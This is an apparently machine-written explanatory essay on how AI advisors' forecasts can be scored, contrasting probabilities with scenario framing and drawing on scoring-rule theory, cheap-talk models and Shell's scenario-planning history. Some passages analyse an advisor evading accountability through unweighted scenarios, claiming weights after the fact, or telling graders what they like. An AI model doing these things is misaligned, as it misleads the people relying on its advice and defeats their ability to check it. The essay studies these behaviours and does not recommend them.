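# Scenario framing and the accountability of AI advisors

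## Scenarios, signposts and probabilities, and how a forecast is scored

Companies, governments and individuals ask AI systems about the future and make plans based on the answers. An AI system used this way is an AI advisor. It can state a probability, which anybody can later compare with what happened, or it can describe several ways things might go and list events to watch for, without giving a probability for any of them. The second approach, called scenario framing, raises a problem of accountability because people know how to score stated probabilities, but it is much less obvious how to score a set of scenarios.

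Suppose a manufacturer buys a mineral mostly from one country, and its purchasing manager asks an AI advisor whether that country will restrict exports within twelve months. The advisor might give a numerical answer, such as a 20% chance of a ban, a 50% chance of a licensing system and a 30% chance of no change. Or it might give a scenario answer, which spends a paragraph on each of the same three futures, gives no percentages, and lists signs to watch for, such as the trade ministry opening a consultation on licenses or customs officers starting to ask exporters who the final buyer is. The same model could produce either answer from the same knowledge.

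The numerical answer is a forecast, a claim about how likely an event is, made before anyone knows the outcome. The scenario answer consists of scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future (IPCC, 2007). It describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods" and puts futures with likelihoods in a separate category. So the advisor is following the IPCC's definition when it leaves out the percentages.

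The consultation and the customs questions are signposts, observable events that are supposed to show which scenario is coming about. For intelligence work, an interview in Statecraft, *How to be a good intelligence analyst*, recommends that policymakers ask for three trends that might occur in a country over the next few weeks, with the signposts for each, so that when they see one event, they know another has become more probable. On this account, a signpost indicates that an outcome has become more probable, but not how probable it is. A licensing consultation makes licensing more likely, but the manager does not learn whether the probability is 55% or 95%.

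Supplying the size turns the signpost into a conditional forecast: if the ministry opens a consultation by June, the chance of a licensing system within the twelve months is 80%. (If no consultation opens, there is nothing to compare the 80% with, a complication that has its own methods.)

Even the numerical answer cannot be scored as it stands. The country might stop sales to military buyers and license everyone else, which could count as either a ban or a licensing system. It might impose an export tax, or announce a ban in month eleven that takes effect in month fourteen. Resolution criteria are rules written in advance to settle such cases. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) describes two things a good rule needs. The first is an objective condition, such as a company "sees a net profit in the first quarter" rather than "has a successful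 first quarter", which people could dispute. The second is an expiry date. Without one, a prediction can never be judged false, because its defender can always reply that the event has not happened yet.

### Scoring the numbers

The usual score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had been arguing for decades about how to grade forecasts, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a formula that is still the common choice. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

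$$(p - y)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, whatever the world does.

Brier's original version sums the squares over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. It suits the mineral question, which has three outcomes. If licensing arrives, the numerical answer scores 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38. It would score 0.98 if there were a ban and 0.78 if nothing changed. An advisor that knew nothing and put a third on each outcome would score 0.67 in every case. The numerical answer therefore beats that score only if licensing arrives, so its advisor took a real risk of doing worse than one that knew nothing.

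Brier's main worry was that a grading system would tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they thought, which he called "playing the system". The squared gap removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*. The score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best, on their own view of things, by reporting exactly what they believe. For someone who believes 80%, it works out like this:

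| Reported probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Score to expect when believing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these rules. A rule that uses the distance between forecast and outcome, instead of the squared distance, lacks the property. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.32 for honestly forecasting 80% but only 0.20 for falsely forecasting 100%, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

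A proper score means little until it covers many questions. If the advisor gives a ban a 20% chance and the ban comes, the advisor scores 0.64 on that yes/no question, but events with a 20% chance are supposed to happen one time in five, so the manager learns little from one bad result. With a long record, the manager can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events an advisor put at 70%, about 70% should have happened. Brier reported such a check on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so those forecasts were too confident.

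A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have given no indication of when it would rain. On the 0-to-2 scale, that constant forecast scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones, scored 0.19. Weather scientists call this kind of improvement over an unskilled reference forecast "skill".

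### Accuracy, reasoning and usefulness

The score tells the manager how close an advisor's probabilities came to events. A person may want to hold an advisor to other things as well. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, treat accountability as the question of who must answer to whom for what, and they work through the "for what" in the case of intelligence analysts. An agency can judge its analysts by whether they turned out right, by how rigorously they worked, or by whether the policymakers who read them were satisfied. With an AI advisor the corresponding standards are accuracy of outcome, quality of reasoning and usefulness for the decision. (Usefulness is not quite satisfaction. A manager can be delighted with advice that loses money.)

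Serious defenders of judging analysts by their reasoning argue that it is unfair to blame them for events nobody could have foreseen, and that people under pressure to be right will herd toward the consensus or pad their records, for instance by taking on more easy questions. Some forecasts also change what they describe. If importers read that a ban is likely and lobby successfully against it, a sound forecast ends up looking wrong. The 2007 US intelligence directive that Tetlock and Mellers discuss leans toward judging the reasoning. Most of its standards concern method, such as describing the quality of sources and keeping evidence apart from assumptions.

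Those who prefer to judge by outcomes answer that, when method is checked, analysts eventually put their effort into appearing rigorous, and that a rough measure of accuracy is much better than none. Some experimental evidence supports them. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability, and found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for results.

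AI systems' reasoning is also hard to judge because the explanation that comes with an answer may not be what produced it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, point out that an audit can test whether the evidence supports a forecast, but passing it does not establish that the written rationale led to the stated probability. A tidy paragraph on each of the mineral scenarios is therefore weak evidence about how the advisor arrived at them.

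A forecast's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but nearly worthless. It also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each one in the wrong spot. That forecast scores badly on standard measures, yet a forecaster writing the public bulletin may find it very valuable. The distinction goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. His *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separated the quality of a forecast (how well it matches events) from its value (how much it helps someone decide), and both of these from its consistency (whether the forecaster reported their real judgment). Outsiders can't observe consistency, but proper scoring rules encourage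 it by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

How useful an answer is to the manufacturer depends on what the company can do about the risk. Say a stockpile costs $2 million and would save the company $8 million if a ban came. Stockpiling is worth it if the chance of a ban is above 2/8, or 25%, so at 20% the manager should hold off. If licensing delays would do the same damage, the relevant chance is 70% and the manager should buy at once. The manager can't do this calculation from the scenario answer. But its paragraph on licensing might prompt the manager to prepare the paperwork early or look for a supplier elsewhere, which three percentages would not have suggested.

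Of these standards, scoring directly measures only accuracy. A good record over hundreds of questions is decent evidence of good reasoning, because luck is unlikely to explain it, but one good call is not. The manager also can't learn from a Brier score whether the advisor was answering the question that mattered to the business.

### The charge and the defense

One objection to scenario framing is that it leaves nothing to score. Whether the country bans exports, brings in licenses or does nothing, the scenario answer had a paragraph about it. Pratt and colleagues describe the human version, a pundit who remarks that a politician "could get elected". The pundit can claim to have been right if the politician wins, and to have shown proper doubt by saying "could" if the politician loses. Signposts without dates or a stated strength do not fix this, because a consultation that leads nowhere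 contradicts nothing the advisor wrote. The lack of a score is also a problem for the advisor's developers, since Pratt and colleagues note that it is hard to improve without a measure of performance to show which methods work.

An AI advisor may answer in scenarios without trying to avoid being held to a forecast. It might have learned to do so from consultants' reports and policy papers, which are full of scenarios. The criticism still applies, because it concerns what the user can check afterwards and not why the model answered that way.

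Defenders of scenarios say they are the honest answer when nobody knows the probabilities. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* argues that people can predict a system's future states if they understand it well and have complete information. Many physical and social systems do not meet those conditions, and for those a set of alternative images of the future helps people think about what might develop. The mineral question could easily be about such a system. The decision may rest with a handful of officials who have not made up their minds, and there may be only two or three earlier cases to compare, all different. A figure of 20% would then be closer to a guess, but the manager might use it in the stockpile calculation as though it were a measurement. Scenario planners also have other reasons for leaving out probabilities.

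The research on AI forecasting does little to settle the dispute, because most of it begins after someone has chosen the form of the answer. Xu and colleagues include a system in their survey only if a language model contributes to a "scored prediction" that people can verify against outcomes, and they explicitly exclude narrative commentary without a scorable forecast. This boundary is sensible because it lets them judge very different systems by results. But it also means that researchers have learned how well AI systems forecast only from settings where someone required a scorable answer. A model could do well on all of the roughly two dozen benchmarks the survey compares, and the purchasing manager would still not know how much to trust three paragraphs and a list of signposts.

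## What theory says about advice that cannot be scored

### Scenarios without weights

Suppose the country in the mineral example bans exports. The numerical answer then gets a poor three-way Brier score of 0.98, against 0.67 for equal weights. The scenario answer has no score until somebody supplies percentages. After the ban, the advisor could say, without contradicting anything in the answer's three paragraphs, that a ban had looked like the most probable outcome all along, at about 60%. That would give it a score of 0.26.

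| Weights on ban / licensing / no change | Score if ban | Score if licensing | Score if no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 |

If the advisor had written down 60/30/10 at the start, it would have risked a score of 1.26. Claiming those weights afterwards carries no risk, because if licensing had happened instead, the advisor could have claimed 60% for licensing. An advisor that does this every time always scores 0.26. An honest forecaster who believes 20/50/30 expects a score of 0.62, and would have to be about 85% sure of one outcome to expect 0.26.

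An advisor with excellent information about the ministry and an advisor with none could write the same three paragraphs, and hardly any event would show which one was informed. Even leaving out the scenario that happens isn't clearly an error, because scenario writers present their scenarios as plausible and don't rule out other futures unless they also say the list is complete.

This argument only concerns scoring against the outcome. A scenario may contain other claims that people can check, for example that the ministry can impose licenses without new legislation, or that a ban would double the price. The advisor could also record its weights in a log that the manager never reads, which would make the answer fully scorable without changing how it looks.

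### Scoring a range

A manager can score an answer that names several possibilities by penalizing each one. For example, the penalty could be 0.25 for every outcome listed, plus 1 if the real outcome is missing. Listing all three futures would then always give a penalty of 0.75. An advisor that puts the chance of a ban at 20%, and the other two futures at 50% and 30%, does better by leaving out the ban. Its expected penalty is then 0.70, made up of 0.50 for the two listed outcomes and 0.20 for the chance of a ban. In general, listing an outcome lowers the expected penalty only if its chance is above 25%. The stockpile becomes worth buying at the same chance of a ban, so a list without percentages tells this manager enough to decide whether to buy it, although not whether a listed outcome has a 26% or a 90% chance.

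For a quantity such as a price, statisticians have the interval score. The forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u* and a chance α that the true value *x* will fall outside it. The penalty is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

With a 90% range, α is 0.1 and each dollar by which the price falls outside the range adds 20 to the penalty. Suppose one advisor says that the mineral will cost $40 to $60 a kilo in a year, and another says $10 to $200. If the price is $55, their penalties are 20 and 190. If it is $63, the first advisor has missed but still does better, with 80 against 190. At $70 the first advisor's penalty reaches 220 and the cautious one comes out ahead. The multiplier of 20 gives the forecaster a reason to state an honest range. Raising the top of the range by a dollar always adds 1 to the penalty, but it removes 20 if the price ends up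 higher still, so raising it lowers the expected penalty until the chance of a higher price falls to one in twenty.

Ranges of probabilities are harder to score than ranges for a mineral's price, because everybody eventually sees the price but nobody ever sees the true probability of rain, only whether it rained. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) uses the example of a forecaster who can only put the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. The paper treats such reports as reasonable when data are limited, but points out that the classical scoring rules cannot handle them.

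Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for forecasts of this kind, so none makes the honest report the only best one, as the Brier score does for single percentages. For example, under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. A rule for ranges must also give "50% to 70%" a score for each outcome. If both scores are the same as for 60%, or worse, a forecaster with an imprecise belief loses nothing by saying 60%. If both are slightly better, say 0.15 and 0.35, a forecaster who believes exactly 60% expects to score 0.23 by reporting the range and 0.24 by honestly reporting 60%. If the range scores better in one case and worse in the other, either some other exact percentage does at least as well in both cases, or some forecaster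 with an exact belief gains by claiming a range.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that inaccuracy is a single number, that it changes continuously with the forecast, that it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and that forecasters always expect their own forecast to be more accurate than any other. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who holds both that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that they may be imprecise. Joyce's two claims and the assumptions cannot all be true, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the last assumption.

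The result has some practical relevance because language models can produce such ranges. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) develops prompts for eliciting them. An AI advisor could therefore give a ban a 10% to 35% chance, but its developer could not use a single score of the usual kind to reward honest ranges as strictly as honest percentages. The theorem is no reason to leave the numbers out, though, because ranges can still be checked against a long record. If events that the advisor puts at 10% to 35% happen half the time, the record will show that its ranges are wrong. Three unweighted scenarios amount to a range of 0% to 100% on each outcome, which no record could contradict.

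### An advisor with a stake in the decision

In the classic economic account, an advisor says less than they know in order to influence the decision. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender whose message affects what a receiver does. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when sending them doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them.

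The mineral buyer's decision fits the standard version of the model if the unknown is the share of next year's supply that the manufacturer should stockpile. Beforehand, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The advisor knows the right share but works for a firm that also rents out warehouses, and so wants the manager to stockpile 4 percentage points more. The manager knows about this bias, *b* = 0.04. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share actually stockpiled and the share that side wanted.

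Exact honesty is not stable, because if the manager believed every figure, the advisor would add 0.04 to the true one. In a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor gives the example of an interventionist who tells the president that the conflict is really serious instead of admitting to a preference for intervention. A manager who expects this kind of exaggeration stops trusting exact figures.

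Intervals can survive. Suppose the advisor reports only which of several intervals contains the right share, and the manager stockpiles the midpoint. Take two neighboring intervals, of lengths ℓ*ⱼ* and ℓ*ⱼ*₊₁, that meet at *t*. When the right share is exactly *t*, the advisor has to be indifferent between reporting the lower interval and the upper one, otherwise it would misreport shares close to the boundary. So the share it would like, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

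$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(t - \frac{\ell_j}{2}\right) + \left(t + \frac{\ell_{j+1}}{2}\right)\right] \quad\text{which gives}\quad \ell_{j+1} = \ell_j + 4b$$

Each interval is 4*b* (here 0.16) longer than the one below it, and the lengths must add up to 1. At most four intervals fit, with lengths of 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. Five would add up to at least 1.6, even if the first had no length.

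| The advisor reports a right share of | Length | The manager stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 1% to 18% | 0.17 | 9.5% |
| 18% to 51% | 0.33 | 34.5% |
| 51% to 100% | 0.49 | 75.5% |

When the right share is 18%, the advisor would prefer 22%, which is 12.5 points from each of the stockpiles on offer, 9.5% and 34.5%. The advisor is vaguest at the top of the scale, the direction in which it has reason to exaggerate, and a greater bias makes it vaguer. At *b* = 0.12 only two intervals remain, and at 0.25 or above the advisor can't credibly communicate anything.

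The advisor doesn't benefit from this. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the expected losses for these four intervals. The manager's is 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 if the advisor were silent. The advisor's is 0.0148, but it would be 0.0016 if the manager learned the exact share every time, so the advisor would be better off if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

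This model is a poor fit as a theory of scenario framing, because nobody in it scores the advisor, which cares only about what the manager buys. The advisor's reports can also be checked, since "18% to 51%" is wrong if the right share turns out to be 60%. The MIT professor is right not to call the sender a liar. The model does include something more like the scenario answer, called "babbling", in which the advisor sends the same message whatever it knows and the manager ignores it. Babbling is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. But with *b* = 0.04 there are also equilibria with two, three and four intervals, and the model doesn't determine which one people will end up in.

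The model also requires the advisor to have a conflict of interest. A shopping assistant that earns commission might have one, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious stake in how much of a mineral a manufacturer buys. Even when Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models such a stake, the models did not switch to intervals without being prompted.

### An advisor who wants to look well informed

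In the second account, the expert has no stake in the decision. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private information, makes a report, and wants to be thought able. An evaluator later compares the report with what actually happened and revises their opinion of the expert. The paper shows that, except in special cases, this arrangement rules out complete honesty, even though checking reports against outcomes would seem to encourage honesty.

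Their simplest case, with numbers from the mineral example, shows how. Everybody initially puts the chance of a ban at 20%. An analyst has a contact in the ministry whose hints are right 70% of the time on average, although neither the analyst nor the manager knows how good this particular contact is. If the contact hints at a ban, the chance rises to 37% by Bayes' rule, which is above the 25% at which the manager should buy the stockpile. But a ban is still less likely than not, so an analyst who wants to be proved right will report that the contact expects no ban. The analyst would report the same after the opposite hint, so the manager learns nothing and doesn't buy.

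An analyst who states the honest 37% still risks losing credibility, because the manager can infer from that figure that the contact hinted at a ban. There is a 63% chance that no ban will follow, in which case the manager will think less of the analyst's sources. With hints of this quality, the analyst has an incentive to report honestly only if the starting chance of a ban is between 30% and 70%.

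*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert whose information varies in strength, as real information does. The expert can send at most two different messages, which convey the direction of the information but not its strength. A signpost without a stated strength has the same gap. If the starting belief leans far enough one way, the expert cannot convey even the direction. In one worked case with two possible outcomes, the expert can communicate only when the starting chance of one outcome is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. No expert, however good their reputation, can communicate when that chance is below a third or above two thirds.

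The finding that experts report coarsely is more robust than these figures, which depend heavily on how the model represents information. In the simplest case, an expert of the same average ability could report honestly anywhere between 25% and 75%. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct an example with three messages instead of two. If experts know how good they are, they may have a reason to exaggerate, because abler people tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

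*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played a version of this game. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters were truthful. But participants also behaved in ways the standard theory doesn't predict, which is a reason for caution before applying the theory to systems that aren't people.

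Of the two accounts, the reputational one fits the charge of evasion better, because the analyst has nothing to gain from the stockpile and blurs the report only to protect their reputation. But the model still differs from the charge in two ways. First, it predicts a drift toward the conventional answer, so the analyst with the hint plainly says "no ban" instead of writing three scenarios. Second, the evaluator in the model understands the expert's strategy and gives no credit for an empty report. When experts care equally about gains and losses in reputation, their expected reputation is the same in every equilibrium, so on average they gain nothing from being vague. The charge therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that the expert fears disgrace more than they value praise, or that the manager remembers the paragraph about the ban as a correct prediction.

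An AI advisor's closest equivalent to a reputation is whatever its developer rewards in training. If the developer compares stated probabilities with events and applies a proper scoring rule, the advisor has no incentive to be vague, because the reward depends on the forecast rather than on an opinion of the advisor's ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that explicit payments could restore truthful reporting if the reports were verifiable. If people or other models grade the answers before the outcome is known, the reward depends on how good an answer looks at the time. Neither 2006 article models this case, because the evaluator in both always sees the outcome.

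The economist Canice Prendergast's work on "yes-men", which Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss, is a closer match. In it, a boss pays an employee according to how close the employee's report comes to the boss's own information, so the employee does best by reporting a guess at what the boss thinks. An AI advisor that learned from grades given this way would write scenarios if its graders liked scenarios and state confident percentages if they liked those. We can't tell from theory which of the two graders prefer.

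### Demanding claims that could be wrong

Requiring the advisor to make a claim that events could refute, as Karl Popper required of scientific theories, is an obvious but insufficient remedy. An advisor can meet this requirement without knowing anything, for instance by predicting that the country will not ban exports at exactly 3:17 p.m. next Tuesday.

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) states this weakness as a theorem about experts who act strategically. Its opening example uses an urn with balls of several colors, but the mineral question works just as well. The manager offers $1,000 to any advisor who will name one of the three outcomes as impossible, and takes back $3,000 if that outcome occurs. An advisor who believes the probabilities are 20/50/30, with the ban at 20%, names the ban and expects to make $400, although it is odd to call a 20% event impossible. An advisor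 who knows nothing can pick one of the three at random. Whatever the country does, the chance of having picked that outcome is one in three, so the advisor expects to break even and has no reason to refuse.

Raising the penalty to $4,000 would deter the ignorant advisor, who would now expect to lose $333. But it would also deter a well-informed advisor who has established that the three outcomes are equally likely. Olszewski and Sandroni want a contract that an informed advisor would accept regardless of what they have learned, and that an uninformed one would refuse.

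More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the manager watches the mineral's price forever, noting each day whether it rises or falls, and demands a theory that always rules out some future pattern of rises and falls. An ignorant advisor can rule out one pattern for the first 20 days, chosen at random from about a million, then another for the next 21 days, another for the 22 after that, and so on. The chance that any of these patterns ever comes up is below one in 500,000, however the market behaves. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that such an advisor can make the risk of being proved wrong as small as it likes, so no fixed penalty deters it, even if it judges its prospects by the worst thing that could happen. Contracts that pay when the data agree with a theory also fail, as do contracts based on many standard statistical tests, including tests of calibration.

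Some tests do work. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a contract, with a small payment in advance and a penalty if certain unlikely data appear, that informed experts accept and uninformed ones refuse. However, an ignorant expert fails only on a narrow set of histories. *Claim Validation* (2014) attributes part of the problem to letting experts stay skeptical. Experts can strategically avoid rejection if they may always doubt a general claim, but a tester can catch them if they must accept that a well-supported claim is probably true. An advisor that answers every question with "several outcomes remain plausible" is much like the skeptic. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, defend Popper's criterion on other grounds, showing that it can expose worthless theories if the informed expert can learn more.

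These theorems are about experts who deliberately randomize and choose what to rule out. They provide no evidence that AI systems do either, and a manager who writes the question removes much of that choice. For example, an advisor asked "Will the country require export licenses by December 31?" cannot answer by ruling out a 20-day price pattern instead.

The manager can also let ignorant advisors in but pay them nothing. Suppose the payment is $10,000 times the amount by which an advisor's three-way Brier score falls below 0.67, the score for equal weights, and the advisor pays the manager if its score is higher. An advisor who correctly believes the probabilities are 20/50/30 expects about $470. One who knows nothing can report equal weights and be certain of receiving zero, but no strategy, including randomizing, guarantees it more. An advisor therefore has to put unequal weights on the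 outcomes to be paid, and three scenarios without weights earn nothing.

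## Why scenario planners decline to give probabilities

Most scenario planners would turn that contract down. They deliberately don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, for reasons that came out of American defense research and an oil company decades before AI advisors existed.

### From nuclear war to the oil market

After the Second World War the US Department of Defense had to choose weapons that would take years to build, for a conflict nobody could describe, against an enemy who would respond with new weapons of its own. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* traces scenario planning to this problem. Herman Kahn, its best-known early practitioner, joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. Kahn had no past nuclear wars to count,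 so he could not use their frequency to estimate how likely one was or how it would go. A scenario could at least give planners what he called "ersatz experience" (quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction*, 2020). Fosbrook's archival history, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), follows this "non-calculative technique" from thermonuclear defense projects into companies in the late 1960s.

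Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous. Its earlier planning system covered the next six years, on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who ran planning at Shell's French subsidiary, had read Kahn and wanted to try something else. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack describes the first attempt. The planners did not know how much natural gas would be available in France, or whether the government would open up an oil market that favored national companies. They combined large or small gas supplies with a liberalized or unchanged market to make four scenarios.

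### The standard procedure

Planners have since invented many other ways of doing this. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos", and *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) counts more than two dozen techniques. But it also reports that consultants had adopted one of them as the default, a two-by-two matrix that came from Shell and a consultancy called Global Business Network. For the mineral buyer, it would go roughly like this:

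1. The planners choose a decision and a period, such as how to secure the mineral over the next five years.
2. They list the driving forces, meaning the developments that could change the answer. These might include demand from battery makers, the exporting country's relations with its customers, and its plans to process the ore at home.
3. They set aside whatever is already settled. Wack called these the predetermined elements and gave the example of heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which means high water at Benares some days later. If a new mine takes ten years to open, nobody can rescue the buyer by starting one now.
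4. From what remains, they pick the two forces that matter most and that they know least about. These are the critical uncertainties. Here they could be whether relations get worse and whether the country builds its own processing plants.
5. Each uncertainty becomes an axis with two ends, which gives four boxes, and the planners write a story for each box.
6. The company tries out its plans in all four stories and lists signposts for each.

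Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, published a ten-step version of scenario planning for managers in the Sloan Management Review in 1995. It adds useful checks on the scenarios, such as whether their outcomes can occur together and whether powerful players would accept the position a scenario leaves them in.

None of the six steps requires a probability, and the matrix can hide large differences in likelihood. Suppose the chance that relations get worse is 80%, the chance that the country builds the plants is 70%, and the two are independent. The four scenarios then have chances of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%, but their boxes are all the same size on the page.

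Wack was dissatisfied with the French matrix for a different reason. Combining obvious uncertainties had produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions", and he came to regard such scenarios as a first draft that helped planners ask better questions. Shell's first company-wide scenarios had the same weakness. The company's managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but they could do nothing with four futures that gave them no basis for judgment. The advisor's three paragraphs on the mineral are a first draft of this kind.

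### The case against percentages

Wack's main argument was that forecasts work while the world stays the same and fail when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Twenty years after Wack's article, Shell economists were still making the same point in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005). In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright reviewed expert judgment, statistical models, prediction markets and other methods, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them for predicting rare, high-impact events.

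The 1982 example is weaker than it looks, because 2.1% is a single figure with no probability attached. A forecaster could have expected growth and still given a recession a 25% chance. Goodwin and Wright's criticism also covers probabilities. If no comparable event has happened before, people have little to base a probability on and may not even know which outcomes to consider, a situation researchers call deep uncertainty.

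The British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed an alternative to probability for such cases. As Derbyshire explains it, Shackle asked people how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, on a scale from zero (it seems perfectly possible) to complete astonishment. This scale makes it easier to add an outcome that was left off the original list. Suppose someone points out to the mineral buyer that the country might impose an export tax. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so if the buyer gives the tax 10%, he or she must take 10 points from the other three outcomes. Surprise ratings have no fixed total, so the buyer can rate the tax as mildly surprising and leave the other ratings alone.

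Shackle also thought that probability suited only decisions that people can repeat. A "crucial" decision changes the circumstances in which the planner made it, so nobody will face it again. For example, a government that picks a new weapon provokes a response that alters the whole strategic situation. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist that he saw an "essential unity" between this theory and the company's scenario planning.

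An AI advisor could give surprise ratings, and a long record would partly test them, as it would ranges of probabilities. But the scale is very coarse for the unsurprising outcomes that most planning deals with. Licensing at 50%, no change at 30% and a ban at 20% could all be rated zero, and the manager would then learn no more than from the unweighted scenarios.

Some planners worry about what readers do with percentages. A busy manager who is told that a ban has a 20% chance and licensing has a 50% chance may prepare for licensing and forget the ban. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes how people round small probabilities down to zero. Its example is US agencies that did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before September 11, 2001, because they found the plot highly unlikely. This is a real danger, but it comes from using the number carelessly.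 If a ban would cost the manufacturer $40 million and a $2 million stockpile would prevent that loss, the stockpile is worth buying whenever the chance of a ban is above 5%. A manager who does this calculation will not ignore a 20% chance.

Readers may still focus on one scenario when planners leave out probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers given several scenarios often fix on one. They also cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, an event she considered very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

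The last argument is the hardest to answer with a scoring rule, because on this view accuracy isn't the goal. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world so that they would notice things they had been missing. A story can do this whether or not it is likely. In 2001, an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. No such attack came, but Montgomery and Nelson credit the exercise with showing that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, a problem they would also have had in a natural epidemic.

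Even so, Wack did not think it was enough to change managers' minds. He thought managers have good judgment when their mental map matches the fundamentals of the real world. A scenario that persuades them of something false makes them worse at their jobs, and someone has to compare the new map with events to find that out.

### Likelihood at Shell

In Wack's own account of scenario planning at Shell, the planners made quite strong judgments of likelihood, although Derbyshire writes that they relied exclusively on plausibility. In September 1972 the planners gave top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their agreement with the oil companies. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners considered the A family the most likely outcome and designed the B family largely to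 show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual.

One of the B scenarios required what the planners called three miracles, the first of them in exploration. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each producing region. With three independent regions, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be 0.3³, or under 3%. So the planners did use probabilities to dismiss at least one scenario.

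By 1973 the planners had dropped the B family and were certain that producers would hold back oil and that prices would rise rapidly during the 1970s. They were still unsure about the date, the size of the increase and how governments would react, so the scenarios varied those. The embargo came that October. Anyone could have checked the central claim, and the planners would have been embarrassed if oil had stayed cheap until 1980.

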